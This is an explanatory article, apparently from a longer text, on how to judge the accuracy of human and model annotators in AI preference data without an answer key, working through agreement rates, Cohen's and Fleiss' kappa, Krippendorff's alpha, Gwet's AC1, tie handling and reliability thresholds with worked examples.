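# Measuring annotator accuracy in preference data without ground truth

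## What preference labels are and why they come without an answer key

Preference data is a record of choices between AI responses. An annotator, either a person or a language model, reads a prompt and two responses, then picks the better one or, if the rules allow, declares a tie. AI developers collect tens of thousands of these choices and train their assistants on them. Public rankings of AI models are based on the same kind of choice.

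Preference data can only be as good as its annotators, and annotators are hard to grade. A teacher can mark a maths test against an answer key, but most preference data doesn't have one. For example, nobody has a list of correct winners for pairs of poems or pieces of advice.

### One pair and what becomes of its label

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes training language models to summarise Reddit posts, and includes a comparison that split the annotators. The writer of the post is engaged and dreads shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother left when she was 14, she fears crying in front of her future mother-in-law and offending her, and she cannot get her bridal party together. Summary A covers more of the post, mentioning doubts about the bridal party and about trying on dresses, but the writer never says she doubts whether to try dresses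 on. Summary B mentions only the fear of breaking down and giving offence, which is accurate but misses most of the point. Four annotators chose A and three chose B.

The post and its two summaries form a preference pair, and each of the seven choices is a human label. A language model's answer to the same question would be a model label. This pair is harder than most because the team picked it from ten disputed ones to show a trade-off. But they usually collected only one label per pair, so a pair like this could enter the training data with either summary as the winner, depending on who labeled it.

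Annotators vary widely. At the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used crowd workers from online job platforms and vetted them by spot-checking their writing. They let the workers apply their own ideas of "helpful" and "harmful". At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, describe two other datasets, MT-Bench and UltraFeedback. Graduate students with relevant expertise labelled most of MT-Bench. For UltraFeedback, the language model GPT-4 rated four responses to each of 64,000 prompts.

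Studies also differ in whether they let annotators declare a tie, which affects the data they collect. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) offered no tie option because they wanted annotators to look harder at small differences. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators could declare ties on 120 pairs, and 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a decisive choice.

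Most labels go into training a reward model, which is a model that reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a score $r(x,y)$. Developers fit the scores with a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the response the annotator picked and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring one an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded winners as probable as possible. The developers then train the assistant itself to produce responses that score highly. Some developers skip the reward model and update the assistant directly on the pairs, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains. Both methods, in their standard form, treat the label as correct, so if the one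 label on the wedding pair is B, training pushes B up and A down.

The other main use of preference labels is ranking models. Bai and colleagues had crowd workers chat with two models at once and converted the win rates into Elo ratings, the chess rating system, in which a 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons. A systematic bias in the annotators therefore affects the rankings as well as the assistant trained on their labels.

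### Which pairs have a checkable answer

Some pairs do have ground truth, meaning a correct label that doesn't depend on what annotators say. If one response solves an equation and the other gets it wrong, anyone can check which is right. Two computer programs can be compared by running the same tests on both. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, gives the example of an instruction to answer entirely in lowercase, where a few lines of code are enough to check which response complied.

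The same lecture compares two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each written by a different AI model. One is in neat rhyming couplets and the other is looser. Which one a reader picks depends on whether they like couplets or find them childish, and neither choice is a mistake. The same is true of tone and of much of what people call helpfulness, which depends on what the person asking wanted. Ouyang and colleagues point out that their annotators had to guess the intention behind prompts they hadn't written.

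Whether a preference label can be checked depends more on how the two responses differ than on their subject. If two programs pass every test and differ only in readability, the tests can't show which is better. Dataset builders also tend to remove the easy cases. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) discarded AI-written research reports with evident factual errors before any annotator saw them and kept the two best candidates for each query, because they judged that a model learns little from lopsided pairs. This is sensible for training, but it leaves mostly pairs that no simple check can decide.

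Liu and colleagues model the lack of an answer key mathematically. Let $p$ be the share of a population that prefers the first response. A careful annotator's label is a random draw from that population's preferences, and a careless annotator's label is a coin flip. Suppose $p = 0.6$ and everyone is careful. Two annotators will agree with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, barely better than chance. Now suppose the whole population prefers the first response, but annotators pay attention only one time in five. The first response gets $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$ of the labels, and two annotators again agree 52% of the time. We therefore cannot tell divided preferences from inattention using only the labels on that pair of responses.

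### Reliability, validity and accuracy

Preference labels are reliable to the extent that other annotators, or the same annotator later, give the same items the same labels. They are valid to the extent that they measure what they are meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) uses measurement theory from the social sciences to link each property to a kind of error. Random error makes the same procedure give different results on different occasions, which harms reliability, while systematic error pushes results in one direction, which harms validity.

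Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, treat reliability as a prerequisite for showing validity, because if annotators cannot reproduce one another's labels, the labels are unlikely to reflect a single truth. But reliable labels are not necessarily valid. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that researchers commonly assume they are, and adds that reliability is much easier to measure than validity.

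Suppose five annotators compare ten pairs of responses to users who asked for a source. In each pair, one response gives a dead link and the other admits to having no link. The annotators never check the links and always prefer the response that includes one. Their agreement rate, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label, is 100%, but every label is wrong if the correct choice is the response that was honest about its source. Adding fifty annotators with the same habit would make the result look more reliable without making it more accurate. Bai and colleagues saw a milder version of this in practice. Their crowd workers often preferred responses containing dead links, even after being told that lying is not helpful.

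Random error does less harm because some of it cancels out. When Stiennon and colleagues used the most common label from three annotators instead of a single label, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%.

Accuracy is the share of an annotator's labels that match a stated standard of correctness, so an accuracy figure means little unless the standard is named. Stiennon and colleagues measured "labeler accuracy" by comparing each annotator's choices with the researchers' own. This was reasonable for their purpose, because they had defined the task as producing summaries that they themselves judged to be good. For an outsider, the figure measures how well the annotators had learned the researchers' preferences.

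### Four standards of accuracy

People who call a preference label accurate may mean that it matches a checkable fact, an expert's considered judgement, the majority view of a named population, or the annotator's own judgement on reflection. Bai and colleagues discuss a pair of responses for which these four standards do not all give the same label. A user asks how US presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant apologises, admits that it does not know and suggests a web search. The other response is a fluent account of the Electoral College with mistakes in it. It gives the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win out of 538, and the winning threshold as 250.

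The apology is better on checkable fact because it contains no false statement. After consideration, the researchers also chose the apology, but they had to decide that its honesty outweighed its uselessness. A civics teacher might weigh these differently. In the wedding pair, checkable fact and expert judgement probably favour different summaries. The researchers' instructions there gave more weight to capturing the essence of a post than to accuracy, which gives an expert a reason to choose the summary with the error.

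No one has published a poll of crowd workers on the election pair. The nearest evidence is that reward models trained on crowd workers' choices scored the fluent answer far higher, which suggests that most of those workers would have picked it. But a person wrote the fluent answer, and the reward models were trained only on text from language models, so their scores may simply be errors.

Two annotators who chose the fluent answer might disagree on reflection. One might switch after learning that its numbers are wrong, while the other might keep it because they think a rough outline is better than nothing. If an accurate label is the one an annotator would endorse on reflection, their final labels are both accurate even though they are opposite.

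| Standard | Better response in the election pair |
|---|---|
| Checkable fact | The apology |
| Expert's considered judgement | The apology, according to the researchers |
| Majority of the crowd workers | Probably the fluent answer |
| Annotator's own judgement on reflection | Depends on the annotator |

The gap between experts and majorities extends beyond a single pair. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, asked raters whether AI responses to people in distress endorsed the user's own reading of events, such as who was to blame. Lay raters, by majority vote, identified only 60% of the cases of endorsement that both clinically trained raters had identified. Lay raters also found a friend-like style about as helpful as a therapist-like style, even though the friend-like style endorsed more. A developer who used the lay majority as the standard would score annotators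 as accurate even when they missed endorsement that the clinically trained raters had identified.

Anyone who appeals to a majority must also specify which group it comes from. Ouyang and colleagues did so, describing their model as aligned to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and themselves. An annotator's own reflective judgement is even harder to determine, because preferences are not always stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants who repeated comparisons after three days chose the same side only 68% of the time.

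### The early published agreement rates

The teams that built the first large preference datasets for language models had no answer key, so they reported how often people agreed. Their figures still serve as reference points, and it matters whose labels were compared.

| Study | People compared | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Annotators with researchers | 77% ± 2 |
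| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Researchers with each other | 73% ± 4 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Annotators with each other, training data | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Screened annotators with each other | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Unscreened annotators with each other | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Researchers with crowd workers | About 63% |
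| Lv and colleagues, 2026 | Experts with each other | 71.4% |

Two people flipping coins would agree on about half of all two-way choices, so 63% agreement is only 13 percentage points above chance. Coefficients such as Krippendorff's alpha correct for chance agreement.

The gap between 77% and 63% reflects how the annotators were managed as well as the annotators themselves. Stiennon and colleagues trained their annotators to match the researchers' judgement, monitored the match and dismissed the weakest performers. Bai and colleagues did not select annotators for agreement. Their task was also open-ended conversation, which is looser than summarising, and they suspected that the roughly 320 examples behind the 63% figure were unrepresentative.

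Agreement also varies with the difficulty of the comparison. Researchers in the summarisation project agreed about 65% of the time on the closest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest. They agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, but discussion can expose a missed error or persuade a researcher to abandon a legitimate preference, and the 95% figure doesn't distinguish the two. In the OpenAI study, annotators who had skipped the screening test agreed with each other more often than those who had passed it.

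The 2026 figure comes from 16 experts, all with at least a master's degree, who judged 5,651 pairs of research reports, with at least three experts judging each pair. It is about the same as the figure for the 2020 contractors. A model trained on the labels could score higher than 71.4%, although Lv and colleagues treat that figure as a practical upper bound. They tested their models against the majority label, the one that most of the experts gave, so a model that always matched the majority would score 100% however often individual experts disagreed.

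Researchers have taken four approaches to judging annotators despite these problems. Some measure agreement and treat consistent labels as a sign of good ones. Some mix in items with known answers and check the annotators' labels against them. Others assume that each pair has a correct but hidden label, and infer it from which annotators agree with each other. And some deny that a disputed pair has one correct label.

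## Agreement coefficients as a measure of label quality

The standard statistics for measuring agreement come from content analysis, a branch of communication research in which people sort texts such as newspaper articles and speeches into categories. Content analysts usually have no ground truth either, and they have argued for decades about what agreement can show without it.

### The case for agreement

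In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Klaus Krippendorff, who devised Krippendorff's alpha, considers three checks a researcher could run on a set of labels. Asking the same annotator to label the items again tests stability, but this is weak evidence because a person can repeat a personal quirk indefinitely. Comparing the labels with a trusted standard tests accuracy and gives the strongest evidence, but such standards are rare, and a researcher who had one for every item wouldn't need annotators. That leaves the third check, which is to give the same items and instructions to different people who work separately and see whether they produce the same labels.

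If annotators don't agree, their labels may describe the annotators more than the items. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) warn in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* that data other observers cannot reproduce may reflect only the idiosyncrasies of the people who made them. If annotators rarely agree and each preference pair gets only one label, assigning the pairs differently among the same annotators would produce a different dataset, and perhaps a different assistant after training.

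When a comparison has two options and one correct answer, exactly one of two disagreeing annotators is right. So if two annotators agree on a share $g$ of the pairs, their average accuracy cannot be higher than $g + (1-g)/2$, whichever answers are correct. The researchers in the summarisation project agreed with each other 73% of the time, so their average accuracy was at most 86.5%. Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers agreed with each other 63% of the time, which limits their average accuracy to 81.5%.

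By the same arithmetic, the minimum accuracy is very low. Two annotators who agree on 73% of pairs could both be wrong on all of those pairs, for an average accuracy of 13.5%. Defenders of agreement statistics accept this possibility. Artstein and Poesio compare annotators to witnesses. If witnesses contradict each other, nobody else can be sure what happened, but witnesses who agree may share a prejudice and all be mistaken.

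Agreement also counts as evidence only if the annotators worked independently. Krippendorff lists practices that raise agreement without making the labels any easier for outsiders to reproduce, such as recruiting close acquaintances, training people without documenting the training, letting them discuss the instructions and settling doubtful items by consensus. By this standard, the 95% agreement that the summarisation researchers reached on comparisons they had discussed is weak evidence of reproducibility. Artstein and Poesio are more lenient about expert annotators, since some judgements are too hard for non-experts. They still want the experts' agreement measured, because high agreement suggests that other experts of the same kind would give similar labels.

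### From raw agreement to kappa

Raw agreement rates are hard to compare across studies because the rate of chance agreement varies. Two annotators labeling at random agree half the time when there are two equally common options, and a third of the time when there are three. Chance agreement also rises when one label is much more common than the others. If 95% of the labels in a two-option dataset are the same, two people labeling at random in that proportion will agree on 90.5% of items on average.

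Most agreement coefficients correct for this with one formula. Let $A_o$ be the observed agreement and $A_e$ the agreement expected by chance:

$$\text{coefficient} = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

The denominator is the largest possible improvement over chance agreement, and the numerator is the improvement the annotators achieved. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance level, and a negative score means the annotators agreed less often than expected by chance. On balanced two-way choices, chance agreement $A_e$ is 0.5, so 73% agreement gives $(0.73 - 0.5)/0.5 = 0.46$. The 77% and 63% agreement rates from the early preference studies become 0.54 and 0.26.

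Correcting for chance can separate results that look alike. Artstein and Poesio describe a 1998 study in which six people judged whether French words had more than one meaning in context. They agreed on 74% of verbs and 78% of adjectives, but the chance-corrected scores were 0.37 and 0.67. Those scores imply that chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement on the verbs and 33% on the adjectives.

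The coefficients differ mainly in how they define chance agreement. Cohen's kappa compares two annotators and calculates chance agreement from how often each one picks each response. If one annotator picks the first response 60% of the time and the other picks it 70% of the time, they will both pick it by chance on $0.6 \times 0.7 = 42\%$ of pairs. They will both pick the second response by chance on $0.4 \times 0.3 = 12\%$, so chance agreement, $A_e$, is 0.54.

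Fleiss' kappa works for more than two annotators. The observed agreement on an item is the share of annotator pairs that agree, so an item labelled A, A and B scores 1/3. The formula estimates chance agreement by pooling everyone's labels, regardless of who gave them. Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa therefore extends Scott's pi, an older coefficient for two annotators that also pools labels.

Scott's pi pools the two annotators' category frequencies to estimate chance agreement, while Cohen's kappa keeps them separate. The numerical difference is small, but people have argued about it at length. In *Kappa*, Di Eugenio and Glass give two examples in which two annotators sort 150 items into two categories and agree on 125. The annotators use the first category 95 and 70 times in one example, and 85 and 80 times in the other. Kappa is 0.672 in the first example and 0.664 in the second, so it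 is higher when the annotators' category frequencies differ more. Pi is 0.663 in both.

Hayes and Krippendorff consider it a serious flaw that a systematic difference between annotators can raise Cohen's kappa, because such a difference is itself a form of unreliability. Artstein and Poesio see a use for this property. If an optimistic stock analyst and a pessimistic one both recommend a share, their agreement is better evidence than the same recommendation from two optimists. But this argument is about how far to trust the labels on which two particular people agree. Someone who wants to know whether a new group of annotators would reproduce a dataset needs the pooled version.

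### Krippendorff's alpha on six pairs

Krippendorff's alpha also pools the labels, but its formula uses disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, calculates both from a table called a coincidence matrix, which can handle missing labels.

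Suppose three annotators judge six preference pairs, choosing response A or B each time, and one annotator skips the last pair. Their labels for the pairs, in order, are AAA, AAB, ABB, BBB, AAB and BB. Of the 17 labels, 8 are A and 9 are B.

The matrix comes from matching every label on a preference pair with every other label on that pair, in both directions. The labels AAB give six matchings: two of A with A, two of A with B and two of B with A. Dividing these counts by the number of labels minus one, here 2, makes the three labels count as three. AAB therefore adds 1 to each of the cells AA, AB and BA. The incomplete pair BB gives two matchings of B with B, divided by 1, so it adds 2 to the cell BB.

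| Labels | A with A | A with B | B with A | B with B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| AAB | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| ABB | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| BBB | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| AAB | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| BB | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 17 |

The mismatches are in the two middle columns, so the observed disagreement is $D_o = 6/17$, or about 0.35.

For the expected disagreement, imagine putting all 17 labels in a bag and drawing two without replacement. There are $17 \times 16 = 272$ possible ordered draws. In $8 \times 9 = 72$ of them an A comes before a B, and in another 72 a B comes before an A. So $D_e = 144/272$, or about 0.53, and

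$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{6/17}{144/272} = 1 - \frac{2}{3} = \frac{1}{3}$$

In other words, the annotators disagreed two-thirds as much as they would have if someone had shuffled their labels across the six pairs.

The skipped label needed no special treatment, because each preference pair counts in proportion to the number of labels it has. But alpha would have been 0.36 if the third annotator had answered B on the last pair, and 0.16 if they had answered A. If a second annotator had also skipped that pair, its one remaining label would have had no other label to be compared with. Krippendorff excludes such labels from the calculation, and alpha for the other five pairs is 0.25. Alpha therefore can't be calculated for a dataset with only one label per pair. Teams that collect their data this way have to estimate reliability from a subset that several people labelled, and the accuracy of the estimate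 depends on how typical that subset is of the full dataset.

### Degrees of disagreement and margins of error

The calculation above counts every mismatch as equally bad, which suits nominal labels because they have no order. But in many preference tasks, annotators rate how much better one response is, for instance on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Two annotators who choose "A is slightly better" and "A is much better" nearly agree, but a nominal coefficient penalizes them as much as if they had chosen opposite ends of the scale.

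Alpha can give partial credit by weighting each mismatch between labels $c$ and $k$ by a squared distance $\delta_{ck}^2$:

$$D_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c,k} o_{ck}\,\delta_{ck}^2 \qquad D_e = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{c,k} n_c\, n_k\,\delta_{ck}^2$$

Here $o_{ck}$ is the entry in the coincidence matrix, $n_c$ is how often annotators used label $c$, and $n$ is the number of labels that can be paired with another label for the same item. For nominal data, the distance is 0 for identical labels and 1 otherwise. For interval data, where the steps on the scale are equal, it is the difference between the two numbers. For ordinal data, where only the order is meaningful, it is the number of labels between the two ranks plus half the labels in each of the two ranks. If annotators used ranks 1, 2 and 3 for 9, 13 and 10 labels, the distance from rank 1 to rank 3 is $4.5 + 13 + 5 = 22.5$.

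The choice of distance can change alpha substantially even when the ratings stay the same. Hayes and Krippendorff had five people rate how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger, on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha was 0.48 with nominal distances and 0.76 with ordinal ones, because most disagreements were only one step apart. Researchers should therefore choose the distance based on the meaning of the scale, before seeing the scores.

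Alpha is also an estimate from a sample. Its sampling distribution has no known formula, so Hayes and Krippendorff approximate it by bootstrapping. Their 40 articles yielded 239 pairs of judgements. They drew 239 pairs at random from these, with replacement, computed alpha, and repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results ran from 0.71 to 0.81. They also estimated about a 1% chance that the true alpha was below 0.70 and a 95% chance that it was below 0.80.

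Redrawing whole items is safer for preference data, because the judgements on one item are related. Redrawing the six pairs in the example shows how imprecise their alpha is. Three of the pairs are unanimous and three are split. About one redraw in nine contains at least five split pairs, which always gives an alpha below zero, while about one in seventy contains only unanimous pairs with both labels present, which gives an alpha of exactly 1. If a dataset has several pairs from each prompt, those pairs are related too, and the bootstrap should redraw prompts, as *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* does for its comparisons between models and people.

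### What counts as the same label

In content analysis, annotators sort every article into the same categories, such as sport or politics. In preference data, the options in each pair are two responses that appear in no other pair. To calculate an agreement coefficient across many pairs, a researcher must therefore decide what the responses labelled "A" have in common, and this decision can completely change the result.

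Suppose two annotators compare a new model with an old one on 1,000 pairs. Each of them favours the new model 90% of the time, and they agree on 85% of the pairs. These figures determine the whole table:

| | Annotator 2 picks new | Annotator 2 picks old |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 picks new | 825 | 75 |
| Annotator 1 picks old | 75 | 25 |

If the researcher codes each label by the model that won, chance agreement is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, and Cohen's kappa is $(0.85 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) = 0.17$. Now suppose the software had put the new model on the left for a random half of the pairs, in the same order for both annotators. If the researcher codes the same judgements as "left" or "right", each annotator picks each side about half the time, so chance agreement falls to 0.50 and kappa rises to $(0.85 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.70$.

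Both numbers are correct, but they use different baselines. Kappa by screen position compares the annotators with people who pick a side without reading, whom they beat by 35 percentage points. Kappa by model compares them with people who know that the new model usually wins and guess accordingly, whom they beat by only 3 points. Most of the annotators' agreement therefore comes from a shared lean towards the new model, and very little from recognising the particular prompts on which the old model did better.

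The appropriate coding depends on what the labels are for. A reward model should learn people's lean towards the new model's responses if those responses really are better, so 0.70 is the more relevant figure for training one. For a developer who wants to find the prompts on which the new model has got worse, 0.17 is more relevant, because the annotators each flag 100 such prompts but agree on only 25.

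The same method can be used to check whether annotators agree mainly because they share a preference for longer responses. Coding each label by whether the annotator picked the longer response removes the agreement that comes from this preference. If kappa then falls close to zero, the annotators were agreeing about little else. Agreement coefficients can't be used to determine whether preferring longer responses is a mistake.

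Each coding can also miss a problem. If two inattentive annotators see the responses in the same order and almost always click the one on the left, their kappa by screen position is near zero, as it should be. Their kappa by model is close to 1, because they nearly always pick the same response and the random ordering makes each model win half the time. Shuffling the order separately for each annotator, as *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* did, fixes this, because two people who always click left will then choose the same response only half the time.

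Artstein and Poesio found an even larger effect in their own data. Their annotators read dialogues and marked the stretch of text that a word such as "that" referred to. Alpha for where the stretches began was 0.998 when they measured each position from the start of the dialogue, but 0.167 when they measured it from the referring word. Annotators nearly always marked something a few lines back, which is very precise compared with picking a random place in the dialogue but barely better than always marking a fixed distance back.

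### The kappa paradox

In 1990, the medical statisticians Feinstein and Cicchetti described results like the 0.17 above, in which annotators agree on most items but still get a low kappa. This pattern, called the kappa paradox, appears whenever one label is much more common than the others. Critics take it as proof that the chance correction is too harsh, because two people who agree 85% of the time seem to be labeling with some accuracy.

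Artstein and Poesio reply that the low score is justified. Reliability means being able to tell categories apart, and if 95% of items belong to one category, annotators who hand out labels at random in that proportion will still agree often and be right often. The informative items are the rare ones. They show that if both annotators use the rare label equally often, kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{\delta}{\delta + \varepsilon} - \frac{\varepsilon}{1 - (\delta + \varepsilon)}$$

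where $\delta$ is the share of items that both annotators give the rare label, and $\varepsilon$ is half the share on which they disagree. In the example, $\delta = 0.025$ and $\varepsilon = 0.075$. The first term is 0.25, the chance that one annotator confirms the other's pick of the old model. The second is 0.08, and the difference is the familiar 0.17. So when one label is rare, kappa mostly measures agreement on that label.

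Kilem Gwet, a statistician, proposed an alternative coefficient called AC1. Gwet's objection is that kappa's chance term describes people who guess on every item, whereas real annotators guess only on the hard ones. AC1 estimates how much guessing goes on from how evenly people use the labels. For two labels, with $\pi$ the average share of one of them, chance agreement is

$$A_e = 2\pi(1 - \pi)$$

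The chance agreement in AC1 is largest when the labels split evenly and shrinks as one label becomes more common, whereas in kappa it grows. For the two annotators who favour the new model 90% of the time, it is 0.18, so AC1 is $(0.85 - 0.18)/(1 - 0.18) = 0.82$.

Gwet is right that annotators don't guess on every item. But AC1 makes its own assumption, that lopsided labels indicate easy items. Two annotators who have both heard that the new model is better, and pick it 90% of the time without reading, would agree on 82% of pairs. Their AC1 would be 0.78 and their kappa would be 0. If the aim is to catch annotators who aren't reading, the defenders of chance correction have the stronger argument.

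AC1 also depends on how the labels are coded. When they are coded by screen position, $\pi$ is 0.5, so chance agreement is 0.5 and AC1 is 0.70, the same as kappa. In medicine, where the paradox first caused trouble, a rare disease is rare however the diagnoses are coded. In preference data, the imbalance exists only because the researcher coded the labels by model. It makes more sense to decide what the annotators should be able to tell apart, and code for that, than to look for a coefficient that gives an acceptable value under any coding.

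### Ties

Allowing ties adds a third label, and annotators differ a lot in how freely they use it. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked people to compare chatbot answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. It kept ties as a separate label because having no preference is a meaningful answer when two versions are so similar. It also warns that raw agreement can mislead when model judges often answer "tie". For example, two judges that each declare a tie on a random 80% of pairs, and pick either answer with equal probability on the rest, will agree on 66% of pairs on average by chance.

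The 120 pairs in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* illustrate how ties and coding together affect alpha. Six models each answered twenty prompts, and five annotators compared the answers two at a time, with an alpha of 0.47. The team had excluded a sixth annotator, whose agreement with the others was 0.49, compared with 0.56 among the other five. Selecting annotators for their agreement raises the reported agreement, though probably only slightly here.

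The team coded each label as the name of the winning model or as a tie. With six models, this makes seven categories, but only three are possible for any one pair. Alpha's chance term is calculated from labels pooled across all pairs, so it includes cases where a comparison between two models receives a third model's name. This underestimates chance agreement and so inflates alpha.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much. Suppose that 0.56 is the five annotators' raw agreement rate and that the six models won about equally often. The annotators declared ties on 23% of pairs, so chance agreement over seven categories is about 0.15, and alpha should be about 0.48, close to the reported 0.47. The same judgements give different values under other codings:

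| Coding of the labels | Agreement expected by chance | Estimated alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Name of winning model, or tie | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| First response, second response or tie, in random order | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| The same three labels, with a tie halfway between the responses | Not applicable (weighted) | 0.40 |

The last row uses ordinal distances, so a disagreement between a tie and a decisive choice counts a quarter as much as a reversal, in which the annotators pick opposite winners. This seems the most natural way to treat ties in most preference data, because a person who sees no difference between two responses has not contradicted someone who slightly prefers one of them.

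A tie was set against a decisive choice in 63% of the disagreements, modestly more than the 54% or so expected if annotators labelled at random and declared ties 23% of the time. The 63% figure is therefore weak evidence that the annotators mainly differed over when to call a tie. Reversals, where two annotators preferred opposite responses, are more informative because they occurred on about 16% of comparisons, whereas random labels would produce them on about 30%.

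Ties are often left out. Where both annotators picked a side, the study found Cohen's kappas between 0.59 and 0.83, with a mean of 0.68, and concluded that people agree well once they pick a side. The same rough figures suggest weaker agreement. Both annotators picked a side on roughly 63% of comparisons and chose opposite winners on 16%, so they agreed on about 74% of the comparisons where both picked a side. If the labels are the names of the six models, chance agreement is about one in six, and 74% gives a kappa of 0.69, almost exactly the reported mean. For a plain choice between two responses, chance agreement is one half, and 74% gives a kappa of 0.48, which is close to the agreement among the summarisation researchers in 2020.

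Leaving out ties also makes the remaining pairs easier, because annotators tend to declare ties on close pairs, and this raises agreement. A study that reports agreement without ties should therefore report how many comparisons it dropped.

### Where the 0.667 and 0.80 thresholds come from

Researchers often treat an alpha above 0.80 as good and one between 0.667 and 0.80 as enough for tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio trace this rule to Krippendorff's 1980 textbook. Jean Carletta brought it into computational linguistics in an influential 1996 paper, applying it to kappa as well as alpha. The reason for the rule was that, in content analysis, correlations between hand-labelled variables tended to be statistically insignificant when reliability was below 0.8. Krippendorff offered the lower boundary very cautiously in the textbook, and later called even 0.800 "a pretty low standard".

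Many medical researchers follow a 1977 scale on which coefficients between 0.4 and 0.6 are "moderate" and those between 0.6 and 0.8 are "substantial". A coefficient of 0.46, which corresponds to 73% agreement, is therefore moderate by medical convention but unusable by the standards of content analysis.

On balanced two-way choices, an alpha of 0.667 requires 83% agreement and 0.80 requires 90%. None of the early preference studies came near these levels without letting people discuss the comparisons first. Their labels were not necessarily bad, because careful annotators can have different preferences. If every pair divides the population in the same proportion and each annotator reports their own preference carefully, the population must split about 95 to 5 on every pair to reach 0.80. If it splits 80 to 20, annotators agree 68% of the time and alpha is 0.36, even though every pair has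 a clear majority. In content analysis, the same score would be a reason to rewrite the instructions, since two trained readers ought to agree on whether an article mentions a candidate.

Alpha also depends on which pairs the researcher picks. The same summarisation researchers, following the same instructions, agreed on about 65% of the closest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, which correspond to alphas of 0.30 and 0.60. A team could therefore double its alpha by choosing easier pairs, and will lower it if it follows the sensible practice of collecting labels on close ones.

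The thresholds were also meant for researchers who draw conclusions directly from the labelled texts, whereas most preference labels are used to train a model. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Dennis Reidsma and Carletta in which agreement coefficients predicted poorly how well a model would learn from the labels. Models learned well from very noisy labels if the noise had no pattern, but badly from fairly reliable labels if the disagreements followed a pattern they could learn. Artstein and Poesio answer that a reliability test is meant to show whether the labels capture anything real, which a model's ability to learn them cannot prove. That is fair, but a developer still needs to know whether the disagreements follow a pattern, and a single coefficient cannot show this.

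Noisy labels affect rankings even less, because rankings depend on averages. Ai and colleagues repeatedly split their data into random halves and estimated from each half how much people liked each of the four advertisement positions. The estimates from the two halves matched almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.97. Averages over hundreds of pairs can be this stable even when individual labels are not. When 60% of people prefer one model, alpha is only about 0.04, but the win rate estimated from a thousand independent labels will be within about three percentage points of 60% in 95% of samples.

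Artstein and Poesio found in their own projects that only coefficients above 0.8 went with labels of reasonable quality, and they would choose 0.8 if they had to set a threshold. But they doubt that one cutoff can serve every purpose, and note that researchers have built useful datasets with coefficients of about 0.7. They would rather see papers report how many annotators there were, whether they worked independently and which labels they confused. Papers on preference data should also report how the researchers coded the labels, handled ties and chose the pairs.

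## Testing whether a model can stand in for a human annotator

Language models label preference pairs faster and more cheaply than people, so developers want to know when a model can replace a human annotator. Most pairs have no answer key, so developers can't compare the model's accuracy with a person's. The usual argument is that where human judgement defines the correct label, a model is good enough if it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other, which is all that employers require of a new annotator.

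This test depends on human judgement being the right standard. It is for the two goldfish poems, so a model only needs to agree with the readers. But crowd workers who prefer responses with dead links are making a mistake, and a model that agrees with them makes the same mistake.

### The MT-Bench comparison

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early argument that a model can stand in for a human annotator. People and GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, compared chatbots' answers to MT-Bench questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen person on 85% of comparisons, while two people agreed with each other on 81%.

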